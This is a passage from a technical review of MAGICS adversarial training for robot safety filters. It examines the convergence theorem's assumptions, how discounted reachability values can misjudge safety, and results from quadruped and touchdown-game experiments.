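Critics of this view object that the worst events may be too rare to show up in trials. Software updates make this worse, because changing the weights produces a new controller, and the old trials tested the previous one. A fleet of 1,000 robots with a monthly update would collect about 720,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, that would show only that the failure rate is below about 4.2 per million hours, and data collection would have to start again after the next update.

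Testers can shorten the count by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a robot falls only after a hard shove, and site records show one such shove per 1,000 hours. To fall less than once in a million hours, the robot must fall on fewer than one in 1,000 shoves. Showing this takes 2,995 shoves without a fall, which a test rig could deliver in days, and the engineers could repeat the test after every update. This method works only if the engineers know how often hard shoves happen and are right that nothing else makes the robot fall. The test would not show, for example, that the robot also slips on wet leaves.

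Engineers can also repeat millions of trials overnight in simulation, but they then have to trust the simulator. Another option is to freeze the safety filter and update only the task policy. Old trials are then still relevant to the filter, but only partly, because the new task policy brings the robot into different states.

The alternatives have a similar problem with updates. A formal proof about one set of weights doesn't cover the next set, so a verifier has to run again. The MAGICS theorem doesn't need a new proof after retraining, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any particular controller. It could reduce the testing needed only if trials showed that controllers from converged runs fail less often, and by how much.

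## Whether real training meets the theorem's conditions

The MAGICS convergence theorem applies only to training runs that meet its conditions. Wang and colleagues trained a quadruped controller for 1.5 million steps and tested it on a real robot, but they don't report checking the conditions for that run. The run almost certainly failed some of them, though not all of these failures matter for the finished controller. Nobody has a practical way to check some of the other conditions.

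### The equilibrium and the starting weights

The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists. Fiez and Ratliff do not address existence, except to remark that Stackelberg equilibria exist when the players choose from closed and bounded sets. Such an equilibrium may not be the kind the theorem requires. In the earlier example of a robot equally vulnerable to shoves from the left and right, the best solution might not even be a resting point of training.

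A strict equilibrium also requires the score to curve in every direction the weights can move, and in many networks it cannot. A ReLU unit with one input weight and one output weight computes w₂·r(w₁x), where r is the ReLU function. Multiplying w₁ by any positive number and dividing w₂ by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the score is constant along a curve of weights. A network with such units has no strict equilibrium at which they are active, unless training adds something like a penalty on large weights.

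This failure probably does little harm, because every point on the curve gives the same controller. A theorem about convergence to a connected set of equivalent equilibria would be just as useful for a robot, but the MAGICS theorem is about convergence to a single point.

The requirement that training start near the equilibrium is a more serious problem. Neural network training usually begins from random weights. The theorem also gives no size for the neighbourhood of convergence, so even an engineer who knew the equilibrium couldn't use the theorem to tell whether a particular start was close enough.

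### Smoothness and noise

Wang and colleagues assume that all their functions are smooth. But the critic's training target contains the smaller of two numbers, the margin at the next state and the critic's estimate there. The target abruptly stops rising when the estimate passes the margin, so it isn't smooth at that point.

Averaging over many states mostly removes this problem. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the critic's estimate is q everywhere. The smaller of the margin and the estimate then averages q − q²/2, and the slope of that average, 1 − q, changes gradually. Real training averages over a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so with a million transitions the slope changes in about a million tiny jumps. These are unlikely to disturb training, but the proof uses second derivatives, which don't exist at the jumps.

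The theorem also requires the errors in the sampled gradients to average out to zero, and it covers only a fixed score. Samples from the replay buffer can give an unbiased gradient for the current score, but the buffer's contents change as the controller and disturbance improve, and this slightly changes the score.

The correction to the critic adds another bias because it uses the inverse of H, the matrix of the score's second derivatives with respect to the controller's and disturbance's weights. Wang and colleagues point out that samples can provide an unbiased estimate of each term in the correction, but inverting an unbiased estimate generally gives a biased one. For example, if H is a single number equal to 1, and the samples give 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, the estimates average 1, but their inverses, 2 and 2/3, average 4/3 instead of 1. Larger batches reduce this bias but don't remove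 it.

### Step sizes and stopping

In the theorem, the learning rates shrink towards zero, and the critic's shrinks faster than the controller's. Wang and colleagues don't report the schedule they used. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) describes a constant learning rate as a common strategy in practice.

With a constant learning rate, noise keeps the weights moving around the equilibrium indefinitely. For a single weight with score −aθ²/2, learning rate α and gradient noise of typical size σ, the typical distance from the equilibrium settles at about σ√(α/(2a)). If a and σ are both 1, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.07. Cutting the rate a hundredfold, to 0.0001, reduces the distance only tenfold, to 0.007.

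The theorem's schedule removes this error, but it can be extremely slow. Suppose the critic's learning rate at update n is 1/n and its error has a curvature of 0.1 in some direction. Without noise, about 23% of the starting error in that direction would remain after 1.5 million updates. Reducing it to 1% would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates. A schedule that started ten times higher would shrink the error in this direction much faster, but it could make training unstable in directions with more curvature.

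In practice, training stops after a finite time, and an asymptotic guarantee doesn't bound the error at that point. Fiez and Ratliff give convergence rates for two players, but these also apply only near an equilibrium.

### The approximate correction

Wang and colleagues adapt MAGICS to two standard reinforcement learning methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and soft actor-critic (SAC). The robot version uses SAC. To make the correction practical to compute in that version, they replace the exact H with an empirical Fisher approximation, which needs only first derivatives.

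This approximation adds up matrices of the form vvᵀ, where each v is a gradient computed from a sample. Its curvature in any direction s is the sum of the squares (v·s)², so it can't be negative. But at a strict local minimax equilibrium, H has one negative eigenvalue for every controller weight. The sum therefore can't approximate H unless the programmer adjusts the signs, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handle this.

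In the earlier example with one weight per network, the exact correction added ω to the ordinary slope, ω − 3, and left an error of 2.25. A correction half as strong would stop the critic at ω = 2 with an error of 2.5, which is nearly as good. A correction with the wrong sign would leave a slope of −3 everywhere, so the critic would never settle.

### One step in the proof

The earlier two-weight game helps to show that the proof can do without its assumption that the score curves downwards in the controller's weights alone. The game violates this assumption, and adding a critic to it gives

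J = ωθ + θ²/2 + 2θψ + ψ²/2

The proof needs a settled pair of actors for every critic near the equilibrium, and the pair must be stable. Here the pair exists for every ω, at θ = ω/3 and ψ = −2ω/3, and it is stable for every τ above 1, as in the original game.

The proof also contains a smaller error. In one of the paper's lemmas, the actors converge to the same weights for every nearby critic, but in this example the weights they converge to vary with ω. The main proof already defines these limiting weights as a function of the critic, so this error also looks repairable.

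### Guarantees from more distant starting points

Researchers have proved convergence for some simpler games without requiring training to start near the solution. Linear systems with quadratic costs are the best understood. For these, Zhang and colleagues only required a starting controller that passes their stability test. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* proves global convergence for a method that also trains a critic and doesn't need the system's equations. Proofs for linear systems don't cover a legged robot, whose dynamics are far from linear because its feet hit and leave the ground.

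Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2023), in *Convex-Concave 0-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, cover a broader class of games in which one player moves first at every step. The score must never curve downwards in the disturbance's choice and, once the disturbance has responded, must never curve upwards in the controller's choice. Their algorithm trains the second player almost to completion before each update to the first. They prove that it reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, and show that reach-avoid problems, in which a robot must reach a target without failing, fit naturally into their framework.

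In the optimisation result behind the guarantee, making both error tolerances ten times smaller can require about 10,000 times as many gradient samples.

A bigger obstacle for robots is that neural networks usually destroy this kind of structure, even when the underlying problem has it. Suppose the score is −(output − 1)², which has a single peak at an output of 1. If a network produces its output by multiplying two weights, w₁ and w₂, the score becomes −(w₁w₂ − 1)². This score reaches its maximum of 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but falls to −1 at the origin, halfway between them.

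The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition allows some of this. When a score is being maximised, the condition requires half the squared length of the gradient to be at least μ times the gap between the current score and the best possible score, for some fixed positive μ. Every critical point is then a global maximum, but the score can still have long ridges of equally good weights. The two-weight network meets the condition with μ = 1 wherever w₁² + w₂² is at least 1/2. The condition fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the score isn't the best possible.

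Wang and colleagues list this condition among those that allow convergence from any starting point, but don't show that the quadruped's objective meets it. A proof would have to cover a score from a critic that is still learning.

### Endless loops and hard games

Training that starts outside the neighbourhood may never settle. Hsieh and colleagues give an example that is almost as simple as the score θψ:

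J = θψ + ε(θ²/2 − θ⁴/4)

where ε is a small positive number. The only critical point is the origin, and it repels the weights. In their simulations with equal learning rates, the weights end up going round a loop at a distance of about 1.15, which contains no critical point at all. Changing the ratio of learning rates only stretches the loop. The threshold theorem doesn't apply here, because the disturbance faces no curvature at the origin.

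This example shows a limit of Proposition 1, the companion result in MAGICS. A high ratio makes most false equilibria unstable, but weights that leave a false equilibrium may cycle instead of converging to a genuine one.

Another of their examples does have a stable solution, with two loops around it. The inner loop repels nearby weights and the outer one attracts them. A run that starts inside the inner loop can reach the solution, while a run that starts between the loops ends up circling. The inner loop is the edge of the neighbourhood of convergence, but you can't tell from the second derivatives at the solution where that edge lies. Noise can also push a run across the inner loop.

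Hsieh and colleagues tried several popular alternatives on these two games, including methods that use second derivatives and adaptive optimisers such as Adam, but these also failed. They caution that it is an open question whether such loops occur in large-scale training.

Even when training doesn't loop, it can take too long to find a resting point. With only one player, gradient descent finds a point where the slope is at most δ in a number of steps proportional to 1/δ², however many variables there are. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that games can be exponentially harder, but their proof covers only games where each player's choice restricts the other's. It did not cover robot training, because a controller's weights don't restrict the disturbance's weights.

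Three papers from 2026 closed this gap for games where each variable lies between 0 and 1:

- Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem stays hard when the players' choices are independent. Their result rests on the widely held belief that no fast algorithm exists for PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria.
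- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the need for that belief. Any algorithm that learns about the score only by evaluating it and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case, even with unlimited computing time between them.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that the PPAD hardness persists when the score is a quadratic and each variable appears in at most three terms.

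All three concern approximate stationary points, where neither player can gain much by a small move. This is a weaker target than a strict local minimax equilibrium, so aiming for the equilibrium doesn't avoid the difficulty.

The results are about worst cases, and the proofs rely on artificial games that encode logic circuits, so a quadruped's training problem could be much easier. But a proof that training converges quickly from random weights would have to rely on some special property of robots or their networks, and the MAGICS proof does not rely on any such property.

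### The theorem as a guide to design

A defender of MAGICS can accept all of this and still value the theorem, because engineers often take ideas from simplified mathematics and then test whether they work. The theorem suggests changing ordinary adversarial training in two ways, by updating the disturbance faster and by correcting the critic. Wang and colleagues tested whether these changes produced stronger policies for a pendulum and a simulated running cheetah.

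The table shows each controller's average result against disturbances from all three training methods. The pendulum figures are win rates, and the cheetah figures are rewards.

| Task and learning method | Faster disturbance, corrected critic | Faster disturbance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C | 74% | 38% | 57% |
| Pendulum, SAC | 70% | 64% | 67% |
| Cheetah, A2C | 1,021 | 309 | 368 |
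| Cheetah, SAC | 1,487 | 1,218 | 1,009 |

The full method came first every time, including in both SAC rows, where the correction was only approximate. So even if the approximation affects the signs, it didn't ruin training. This supports the defence, at least for these tasks.

The middle column shows that making the disturbance faster without correcting the critic gave worse results than doing neither in three of the four comparisons. Oh and colleagues describe a similar method for their quadruped filter. Their disturbance learns faster than the controller, and their critic trains against a slowly updated copy of itself, but they mention no correction for the actors' response. The filter's good results in simulation are therefore better evidence for it than the MAGICS theorem that Oh and colleagues cite.

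The theorem can be a good reason to try an algorithm, and experiments can show that the algorithm works, but neither justifies claiming that a particular controller is at an equilibrium. That claim requires measurements of the training run that produced the controller.

### How to tell whether a run has converged

A flat reward curve is weak evidence that training has converged to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues describe their cheetah runs as converging to one and show reward curves over five random seeds. But in the two-weight game at τ = 1, the weights circle forever, and the score averaged over a full turn is exactly zero, the same as at the equilibrium. A smoothed curve would therefore be flat at the equilibrium score even though the weights never converge.

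The size of the gradients is a better test. Wang and colleagues base their stopping rule on it but don't report the sizes their runs reached. An engineer can measure them accurately by freezing the networks and averaging the gradients over a large batch of fresh samples. Averaging over recent training steps could hide a loop, because the gradients also average to zero over a full loop.

Noise makes every measured gradient nonzero, even at an equilibrium. An engineer can account for this by measuring again with a larger batch. If the true gradient is zero, a batch 100 times larger should make the measured gradient about ten times smaller. If the measured gradient instead levels off as the batch grows, training hasn't reached an equilibrium.

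Gradients are small near both genuine and false equilibria, so the engineer also needs to test the curvature. Software can estimate the most extreme curvatures of a large network without storing the full matrix of second derivatives, but it has to handle the kinks in the critic's target carefully. In the example with evenly spread margins, the average has a curvature of −1, but differentiating the samples one at a time gives zero.

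A more direct check is to nudge the weights and see how the score changes. At a genuine equilibrium, small changes to the disturbance's weights should raise the score, since the disturbance is trained to lower it. When testing a change to the controller, the engineer has to let the disturbance adjust before comparing scores, because a harmful change can look like an improvement until then, as in the two-weight game. With thousands of weights, there are too many directions to test them all, so nudging can expose a false equilibrium but can't prove that an equilibrium is genuine.

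Repeating the training from different random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck. *Turning Safety into Competence* does this for its task policies, whose win rate in the symmetric game between two quadrupeds averaged 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over five seeds. The strongest available opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against the paper's method, compared with 54 to 75 points against the alternatives. The paper does not report the spread across seeds for the safety controller trained with MAGICS, and it reports no gradient sizes.

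Comparing runs with different random seeds can mislead an engineer about convergence, because two runs may converge to different equilibria, and two runs that are still circling may have similar win rates. Comparing late checkpoints from the same run avoids the problem of different equilibria. The engineer should compare the controllers' actions in the same states, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. If the actions at 1.5 million steps still differ noticeably from those at 1.4 million, the controller hasn't converged, even if its reward curve is flat.

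## Whether reaching the equilibrium makes particular states safe

An engineer can't determine from convergence alone whether a robot is safe in a particular state, such as walking towards a staircase at 1 m/s. This is true even if the training run passes every available check, with gradients that have vanished, late checkpoints that choose the same actions, and weights at a strict local minimax equilibrium.

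### Equilibria where the robot fails

At an equilibrium, no small change improves the controller, but the controller may still fail to keep the robot safe. When the cart from the earlier examples is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, its safety value is −0.3, so even the best controller hits the wall under a full push. With perfect training, the critic would output −0.3 for this state, but the controller still couldn't prevent that crash.

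A controller at a local equilibrium can also fail where a better one would succeed. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and its controller has one weight, which sets how far it steers to either side. Under the worst push, the best path on the right clears everything by 0.5 m, while the best path on the left has a margin of −0.2 m because there is a wall on that side. Each path is better than its neighbours, so both are local equilibria. A training run that starts near the left one converges to a controller that crashes under the worst push.

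*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines each policy's safe set as the states from which that policy keeps the robot safe. This set always lies inside the robust safe set but can be much smaller, and the MAGICS theorem gives no lower limit on its size.

### Averages over sampled states

In MAGICS, the training score J is the critic's estimate averaged over states from the replay buffer. A controller can therefore raise its score by doing slightly better in common states, even if it fails in a rare one.

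Suppose a controller has a single weight θ, and 99% of its samples come from a common state and 1% from a rare one. The safety value is 0.5 − θ² in the common state and 0.5 − (θ − 1)² in the rare state. Setting θ to 0.5 keeps both states safe, with a value of 0.25 in each. But the average over the samples is highest at θ = 0.01, where the value is almost 0.5 in the common state and about −0.48 in the rare one, so the robot fails in the rare state even though a different θ would have kept it safe there.

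A larger network could avoid this trade-off by treating the two states separately. But it would still learn slowly about the rare state, because only 1% of the samples used to compute each gradient come from that state. It would learn nothing directly about a state that never enters the buffer.

The critic has the same weakness, because it is trained to minimise an average squared error. A critic that is wrong by 1 m in one state out of 10,000, and exact everywhere else, has the same average squared error as one that is wrong by 1 cm everywhere. A filter could allow for the 1 cm errors by adding a small safety margin, but the single 1 m error could cause the robot to hit a wall.

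Convergence gives a stronger guarantee about individual states when a table replaces the network. Rao and colleagues analyse a method that stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and disturbance, and updates all of them in each round. For a finite number of states, they prove that the policy keeps the robot inside its safe set once training has converged. Such a table is infeasible for a quadruped with 36 continuous state variables.

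### Whole policies and single states

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium between whole policies generally differs from the equilibrium in the Isaacs equation, which describes a separate game at each state.

The Isaacs equation requires the right action even in states the controller would never choose to visit, but the controller's score may not depend on those actions. Suppose a robot always starts at a junction, where one door leads to an empty hall and the other to a staircase. A controller that always chooses the hall gets the same score from the junction whether or not it would stop at the stairs.

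This matters for a safety filter because the task policy chooses where the robot goes. It might take the robot to the top of the stairs before the fallback policy takes over. MAGICS reduces the problem by averaging over all the states in the replay buffer, so the stairs are included if the robot explored them during training, but they may have little weight in the average.

Another difference is that the disturbance network in MAGICS can't respond to the control that the controller has drawn, whereas the adversary in the Isaacs equation can. This is because the controller and disturbance in MAGICS both draw their actions at random from distributions that depend on the state.

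Suppose a robot can dodge left or right. A push in the same direction knocks it over, for a margin of −1, and a push in the other direction leaves it standing, for a margin of 1. In the Isaacs equation, the push can depend on the dodge, so the worst push is always in the same direction and the value is −1. If the controller instead chooses its direction by a fair coin toss and the push can't depend on the result, the average margin is 0 whichever way the push goes. A value of 0 counts as safe even though the robot falls half the time.

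The two approaches give the same values if the controller doesn't randomise, can choose its action in each state independently, and does as well as possible from every state. A network with limited capacity that is trained on an averaged score may not meet the last two conditions.

### How discounting hides distant failures

Even a critic with no error in any state can give the wrong answer, because it learns a discounted version of the Isaacs equation. For a state x followed by x', its target is

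(1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{g(x), V(x')}

where g is the safety margin and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1.

Without discounting, the equation for a parked cart whose margin is always 1 becomes V = min{1, V}, which every number up to 1 satisfies. Discounting leaves V = 1 as the only solution. As the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* explains, discounting makes the update a contraction, so each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous value.

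The discounted solution can have the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure k steps away, when it drops to −1 and stays there. At the failure, the learned value is −1. One step earlier, it is (1 − γ) + γ·(−1) = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back multiplies the gap between the learned value and 1 by γ, so k steps before the failure the learned value is

1 − 2γᵏ

The true value is −1 in all of these states, but the learned value is positive whenever γᵏ is below one half. At γ = 0.99, the learned value is positive in every such state 69 or more steps from failure, which is about 1.4 seconds or more for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

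Shallower failures stop making the learned value negative at a smaller k. If the margin drops only to −0.1, for example because the robot's torso sinks just below the permitted height, the learned value is 1 − 1.1γᵏ.

| γ | Steps before failure at which the state looks safe, final margin −1 | Time at 50 Hz | Steps, final margin −0.1 | Time at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.14 s | 1 | 0.02 s |
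| 0.99 | 69 | 1.4 s | 10 | 0.2 s |
| 0.999 | 693 | 13.9 s | 96 | 1.9 s |

The critic in MAGICS uses the next state's margin instead of the current one, which shifts these figures by one step.

Discounting alone can make the safe set too large but never too small, so any error it causes counts unsafe states as safe. The discounted value is an average, over possible stopping times, of the worst margin up to that time, and stopping early can only leave out bad moments.

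For the cart at 3 m/s, with 50 updates a second and γ = 0.99, an exact solution of the discounted equation labels every distance above about 1.27 m as safe, but the cart needs 1.5 m to stop. Starting from 1.3 m, it would hit the wall at about 1.1 m/s even with full brakes. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the boundary to about 1.47 m.

A filter can't correct this by rechecking at every step. In the example with a final margin of −1, the value turns negative 68 steps before the failure, but by then no controller can prevent it. More training doesn't help either, because the critic already satisfies the equation it was trained to satisfy.

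### Raising the discount factor

Fisac and colleagues, who introduced this discounted equation in 2019, proposed raising γ towards 1 during training. Early updates then contract strongly, and later ones approach the true value. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its main baseline and raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99. In the example with a final margin of −1, that raises the limit from 7 steps to 69, but more distant failures remain hidden.

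Raising γ further can amplify the critic's errors. If its output differs from its target by at most ε in every state, its error relative to the discounted value is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε at γ = 0.999. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the bound is 10, which is useless when margins lie between −1 and 1. These are worst-case bounds, but they show why engineers can't simply set γ to 0.999999.

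Chen and colleagues separate the two roles of γ. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number of steps ahead along a recorded path. It includes the critic's estimate at the end of that stretch some of the time, and less often for longer stretches. The parameter λ controls how far ahead the stretch extends, and δ controls how often the method uses the estimate. The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, so an engineer can raise λ without losing that property.

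The method still has a limit at fixed settings. With λ and δ both at 0.99 and no cap on the lookahead, the example state looks safe from 167 steps before failure instead of 69. Chen and colleagues found that, on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, their method located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than the discounted baseline did. The method evaluates one given policy, so it doesn't replace the game between a controller and an adversary.

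### Preserving the sign of the value

Another remedy is to discount the margin by multiplying it by a positive number, which can't change its sign. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, do this and prove that the resulting update is still a contraction. In its simplest form for safety, with one fixed policy, the equation is

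V(x) = min{g(x), γ·V(x')}

In the example, the value k steps before failure is now −γᵏ, which is negative however far away the failure is.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a car with three state variables that had to avoid a circular region. The boundary of the learned safe set closely matched that of an undiscounted grid solution, although the values differed. The method doesn't yet include disturbances, and they leave open whether training a neural network with it always converges.

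Feng and colleagues use the same kind of discount in a game that does include a disturbance. Their method converges without discounting because it works backwards over a limited time horizon, but they offer discounting as an option that can help the network learn to reach a target sooner. Because the horizon is finite, the method can't detect a failure that happens after the horizon ends.

The equation printed in the MAGICS paper would also preserve the sign. With its target term removed, it takes the smaller of (1 − γ)g(x) and γ times the next value. But the loss that the critic minimises uses the ordinary discount, so the trained critic lacks this property. Rao and colleagues also use the ordinary discount when training against adversarial disturbances, and rely on γ approaching 1 to make the sign correct.

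*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that preserving the sign creates a numerical problem. The values shrink towards zero as failure gets further away. At γ = 0.99, a state 693 steps from failure has a value of about −0.0009, while a state that is safe forever has a value of exactly 0 because its discounted margin keeps shrinking. The critic has to distinguish these two values, and even a small fitting error can reverse a state's safety label.

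Wang and Zhang avoid small numbers by learning yes-or-no labels. They start with all the states that aren't failures. In each round, they keep the states from which recorded data show a good enough chance of reaching the previous round's set without a violation. After k rounds, the set should contain the states from which the robot can stay safe for k more steps.

They compared their method with that of El-Hajj and colleagues on a car that had to avoid an obstacle. Their method labelled 0.42% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.21% for the other method, and rejected 0.62% of safe states, compared with 0.91%. It trained in 46 seconds, while the other method took 50 minutes. Its sets stopped changing after 20 to 23 rounds, or about two seconds of driving, so this experiment didn't test failures further in the future, where yes-or-no labels should help most.

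### What a perfect filter would achieve

All these errors matter for theorems that assume a perfect safety filter, one that replaces every action that could take the robot out of its robust safe set and no others.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter does not reduce a single robot's long-run performance. The proof assumes that every training episode starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded, the environment follows fixed rules, and a perfect filter exists. Under these assumptions, the robot stays safe throughout training, whatever actions its task policy proposes. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter in place. If it finds the best policy for the filtered environment, that policy running through the filter performs as well as the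 best safe policy.

The last result follows from the definition of a perfect filter. Any safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward in the filtered environment. Any policy run through the filter is safe, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The comparison is only with safe policies, so a racing robot that is allowed to crash might still record faster laps.

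Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter relied on the critic's value. The other simulated the fallback policy and allowed an action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, in this case a stop. Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The critic-based filter had some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to approximation error, but fewer than either method without a filter. With either filter, the car performed the tasks at least as well as it did with the unfiltered methods.

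The rollout filter also used a learned fallback policy, but the filter's guarantee depended on the car being able to stop and on the simulation being correct, not on the policy's training having converged. A walking robot mid-stride has no equally simple safe state.

### The touchdown game

*Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, extends this kind of theorem to two competing robots and tests a filter trained with MAGICS. Two quadrupeds start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 m long and 3 m wide, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster counts as causing it.

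The theorem about Nash equilibria between filtered robots assumes that both filters are perfect, that the game starts inside both robust safe sets, and that both robots play only safe strategies. The proof is by contradiction. If one robot could gain by switching to another safe strategy, its filter would let that strategy through unchanged. The robot could then make the same gain in the filtered game, so the policies would not have been at equilibrium there.

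The experiments replaced the perfect filter with networks trained using MAGICS. When the critic rates the task policy's action as unsafe, the filter runs a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a similar action that the critic rates as safe. If it finds none, the fallback policy takes over. The task policies then trained for 5,000 rounds with the filter in place so they could learn to work with it.

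The study compared this method with four others that learn safety and the task together. One ends a training episode at the first violation, one subtracts a fixed penalty, and two limit the expected number of violations, either directly or through an adjustable penalty. The researchers also tested each of the four with the MAGICS-trained filter added afterwards. The table shows the percentage of simulated games without a safety violation, in the symmetric game and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

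| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | – | 90.0% | – | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 84.2% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 75.9% | 89.2% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Direct limit on violations | 65.3% | 84.3% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adjustable penalty | 69.1% | 91.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

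The policies trained with the filter were safer than every unfiltered method in both games. Each figure comes from 31,200 games, so a safe rate of 90.0% means about 3,100 had a violation.

Adding a filter after training could also hurt performance. In the attack-and-defence game, the method that ends episodes at a violation won 68.1% of its games without the filter and only 46.0% with it, while its safe rate barely changed. The policies trained with the filter won 77.5%. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which requires a perfect filter and a policy that is optimal for the filtered environment.

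The researchers then had the real robot play against a person, with ten trials in each role. The four comparison methods had no filter in these trials.

| Training method | Attacking: safe | Attacking: touchdown | Defending: safe | Defending: held until time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 80% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 60% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Fixed penalty | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
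| Direct limit on violations | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Adjustable penalty | 20% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Only the direct limit on violations had a better safe rate than the filtered robot in either role. It was safe in all ten defending trials because the robot crossed the field without contesting the attacker, and it lost all ten games. The filtered robot also faced the fastest opponent, as the person's peak speed averaged 2.1 m/s against it as attacker and 2.4 m/s against it as defender. These results favour the filtered robot, but with ten trials per role, its true violation rates could be as high as 51% and 39%.

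### Why the filtered robots still failed

Errors in the critic or fallback policy probably caused some of the violations, but the safe rates don't measure those errors directly. Some games may have started outside the robust safe set. The study counts a collision as a failure for both robots and uses fault only to decide who loses, so a robot can fail because its opponent runs into it. On a small, closed field, a fast opponent that doesn't avoid collisions could probably corner even a perfectly controlled robot. In that case, the usual starting positions would be outside the robust safe set, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

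Some of the simulated opponents also broke another of the theorem's assumptions, because they had no filter and didn't restrict themselves to safe play. This shouldn't affect the safety of a robot inside its robust safe set, since the definition of that set allows for any action by the opponent. It could matter a lot outside the set, where the robot's survival may depend on the opponent's mistakes.

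The simulated results suggest that the filter's safe rate depended partly on the task policy. In the attack-and-defence game, the same filter produced safe rates between 69.1% and 87.9%, depending on which policy it supervised. Unsafe starting positions alone don't easily explain such a wide range. The policies trained with the filter had also learned that violations lose games, so they could avoid situations that the filter handled badly, which probably accounts for some of the 87.9%.

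An engineer could learn more by replaying each lost game from its starting position against the same opponent, with the fallback policy in control throughout. If the robot survives, the original failure was avoidable, and the filter either intervened too late or chose the wrong correction. If it fails again, the cause could be the starting position or the fallback policy. A stronger controller that survived from the same position would show that the fallback policy was the cause, but another failure wouldn't prove that the position was unwinnable.

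## Whether the trained disturbance is the worst one the model allows

The safety value of a state is defined for the worst disturbance within the bound. Training replaces that worst disturbance with the output of a disturbance network. At a strict local minimax equilibrium, no small change to the network's weights would do more harm to the robot, but a large change still might. If so, the controller has trained against a less harmful disturbance than the worst one, and the critic's estimate of the robot's safety is too high.

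### A disturbance that is only locally the worst

Suppose the controller has one weight θ, the disturbance has one weight ψ between −3 and 3, and the robot's smallest margin is

J = 1 − θ² + θψ + ψ²/2 − ψ⁴/8

At the origin, both gradients are zero and the second derivatives are a = −2, b = 1 and c = 1. Since c is positive and a − b²/c = −3, the origin is a strict local minimax equilibrium. The Jacobian of the learning process there has trace −2 − τ and determinant 3τ, so runs that start nearby converge to the origin at every learning-rate ratio τ, with a reported margin of 1.

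The table shows the margin for this controller, with θ = 0, as the push gets stronger.

| Push ψ | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.34 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 1.375 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −4.625 |

Gentle pushes make this robot safer, as they might if a nudge made it widen its stance. Gradient training changes the disturbance only in directions that immediately lower the safety margin. A disturbance that starts near zero therefore never gets past 1.41, where the margin peaks, and training never finds the pushes above 2.34 that knock the robot over.

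Measuring gradients or perturbing the weights slightly wouldn't reveal the problem, because the origin passes both tests. Raising τ wouldn't help either, because a higher τ destabilises only false equilibria and this one is genuine. Training found the best controller, since the worst push leaves a margin of −4.625 − 3|θ| − θ², which is largest at θ = 0. But it overestimated that controller's margin by 5.625. A filter that relied on this estimate could let the task policy enter a state where no controller can guarantee the robot's safety.

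Starting training with a strong disturbance can make the controller worse. When training starts at θ = 0 and ψ = 2.5, the disturbance moves to its limit of 3, and the controller shifts to θ = 1.5 to counter it. This improves the margin against that disturbance from −4.625 to −2.375, but lowers the margin against an equally strong disturbance from the other side from −4.625 to −11.375.

### The MAGICS tournaments

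Wang and colleagues tested every controller from their three training methods against every disturbance, playing five sets of 100 games per pairing. The "ablated" method leaves out only the critic's correction, and the "baseline" also leaves out the faster disturbance.

In the pendulum task, the controller had to swing a rod upright with more than five seconds left and then keep it within 10 degrees of vertical. In the Half Cheetah task, the controller drove six joints while the disturbance applied extra torques to the paws. The figures below are the controller's win rates for the pendulum and its average rewards, with their spread, for the cheetah.

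| Task and learning method | Controller | Against MAGICS disturbance | Against ablated disturbance | Against baseline disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
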